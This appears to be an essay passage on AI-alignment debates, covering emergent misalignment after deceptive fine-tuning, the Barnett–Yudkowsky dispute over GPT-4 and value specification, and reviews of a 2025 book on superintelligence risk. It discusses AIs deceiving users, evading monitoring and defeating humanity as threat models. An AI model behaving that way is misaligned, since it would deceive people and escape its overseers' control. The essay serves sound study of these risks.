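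The result faintly resembles Goertzel's goal drift, but he was thinking of small errors that accumulate as an AI rewrites itself, whereas here people made one deliberate change and the model's character shifted all at once. Yudkowsky's footnote in *Creating Friendly AI* about an AI that picks up retaliation from human literature may be closer. Human writing contains many villains, and training a network on that writing and then teaching it to deceive people may make it more likely to answer as a villain would. The experiment doesn't prove this mechanism, which is a guess.

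### Whether understanding was ever the problem

GPT-4 generally does what users mean rather than what they literally say, and it gives sensible answers to ordinary moral questions. Barnett argued that the people at MIRI should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than they used to. He was careful to say that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. His claim was that they had described two difficulties:

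1. writing down a function that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would, in a form that people can consult and a machine can use;
2. getting an AI to pursue what that function rates highly.

Barnett thought GPT-4 had greatly reduced the difficulty of writing down a function for judging outcomes, because people can ask the model whether an outcome is good. He made no claim about whether an AI would pursue the right outcomes.

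Barnett had decent textual evidence for his claim. In an essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, Yudkowsky imagined a man who asks a genie to get his mother away from the middle of a burning building, and the genie hurls her out of it. The wish left out most of what the man cared about. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its orders were only to fill a cauldron, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at such a task.

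Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said the complexity of human values mattered because someone has to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which is a different and much harder job than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well need good bearings but was never impossible for lack of them. He admitted that he had not expected anything like GPT-4 and so had not worded his older explanations to rule out Barnett's reading.

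The record from the early 2000s mostly supports Yudkowsky on this point, since *Creating Friendly AI* was already more concerned with the structure of an AI's goals than with its ability to learn concepts. But other early arguments did depend on machines getting the concepts wrong. Kaj Sotala's 2012 draft made one such argument, and language models are good evidence against it for everyday cases. Soares himself accepted that one possible reason for pessimism, that humanity would be completely foreign to the AI, does not apply to language models. Their familiarity with humanity also weakens the old comparison of an AI to a mind picked at random.

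Soares objected to Barnett on different grounds. He thought the hard part of specifying values was identifying something that stays good when a powerful system optimises for it, and that sensible answers to moral dilemmas don't show that anyone has done this. Suppose a model rates 999 plans in 1,000 correctly and mistakes the other one for an excellent plan. Someone who asks it about ten plans has a 99% chance of seeing no mistakes. A superintelligence that searches a million plans for the highest rating will find about 1,000 overrated ones. If only ten of the million are truly excellent, a plan picked from those with the top rating has about a 1% chance of being one of them.

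Barnett anticipated part of this. He thought it was unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, and inconsistent with the essay about the genie, which appeals to judgements the wisher's own brain would make. His argument is persuasive as a reading of the essay but less persuasive as a plan for a powerful AI, because a person with ordinary judgement would also make mistakes if asked to rate a million strange plans.

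Others in the discussion tried to work out what GPT-4 newly makes possible. One suggested that because the instruction "call GPT and ask it what's good" is very short, a designer now has to put far less information into the AI's goals. Somebody answered that an instruction to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever picks up is just as short. The comparison is a little unfair, since a human would be too slow and would lack most of the context, while developers could build a language model into the system it was advising. But developers would still need a way to make the short instruction the system's goal.

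Another commenter argued that the desired goal's chances depend on how much simpler it is than its rivals for a system that already understands the world. Suppose training favours simple goals, as AIXI favours short programs, and halves a goal's chances for each extra bit needed to specify it. For a system that knows nothing about the world, "do what people value" might take 1,010 bits and "get high ratings" 1,000, which makes the ratings goal 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. Once the system understands both ideas, it might need only 20 bits and 10 to specify them, but the ratings goal is still about 1,000 times as likely because the difference is still 10 bits. If understanding instead reduced the figures to 12 and 10, the ratings goal would be only 4 times as likely. Nobody knows the real figures, and actual training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows that better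 understanding helps only if it narrows the difference.

Several people pointed out a weakness in Yudkowsky's distinction between predictions and preferences. If GPT-4 reliably acts on its grasp of what people want, it is unclear how anyone could know that it merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett took the more optimistic view that GPT-4's apparent ethics are probably real, and that alignment carries over to new situations as well as other things networks learn do. He granted that this doesn't immediately make smarter AIs easy to align. The insecure-code experiment challenges his view because it shows how little training can undo the good behaviour. He could reply that it also shows broad dispositions spreading from narrow lessons, and that good ones might spread in the same way.

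Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, gave the most useful answer. He accepted that current language models do care about people's preferences, but doubted that powerful AIs would care robustly, with no competing aims and under much stronger pressure to optimise. He also said what would change his mind, for example a language model that users could not trick into breaking its rules, even without input or output filters. Few people on either side committed to such a test.

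### The same quarrel over a book

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow modern AIs rather than craft them, adjusting billions of numbers without knowing what the numbers do, so the companies can't choose what goals an AI ends up with. They mainly compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. MIRI had already used that example in a 2017 research agenda. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

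The argument has changed since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky no longer relies on a hand-written seed AI or a list of supergoals, and much of the argument now depends on the opacity of neural networks. But it is still a general argument about any superintelligence produced by methods of this kind, and readers disagreed about it much as Goertzel and SIAI had.

The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution proved too little. Evolution had no way to anticipate contraception or correct for it, whereas developers can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones they expect it to meet later, and retrain it when they dislike the results. He also argued that an imperfectly aligned AI would not necessarily be disposed to kill everyone. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that its case depends on a very fast takeoff, for which it offers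 little support. If abilities rise gradually, people can learn from each generation of AIs how to handle the next.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. Even if progress is gradual, some AI will be the first that could defeat humanity if it tried, and all earlier tests will have been on AIs that couldn't. Defenders can say much the same to MacAskill, since retraining removes only the faults that developers detect, and METR also worried about models that learn to evade monitoring. Harms is right that a slow takeoff doesn't remove the difference between AIs that could win and those that couldn't. How much this difference matters depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one, and gradual progress makes a close resemblance more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares think no resemblance would be close enough,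 while their critics think people could learn most of what they need on the way. Neither side can prove its view by experiments on weaker AIs.

Some readers fall back on asking whose judgement has been good in the past. An earlier essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued for discounting Yudkowsky's judgement. It claimed that he had made a dramatic, overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, and that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very sure of a fast takeoff. Its author later admitted to picking the examples without checking that they were representative, and to giving too little argument for the main conclusion. One critic replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that the point of listening to such people is to learn which ideas to take seriously, not to borrow their exact probabilities.

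That reply works well for the claim that advanced AI could be very dangerous, which Yudkowsky was among the first to take seriously, but less well for a book that says everyone *will* die. The essay responds that, now that most people in the field take the risk seriously, it matters a good deal whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 99%. A record of spotting important ideas early does little to help choose between those numbers.
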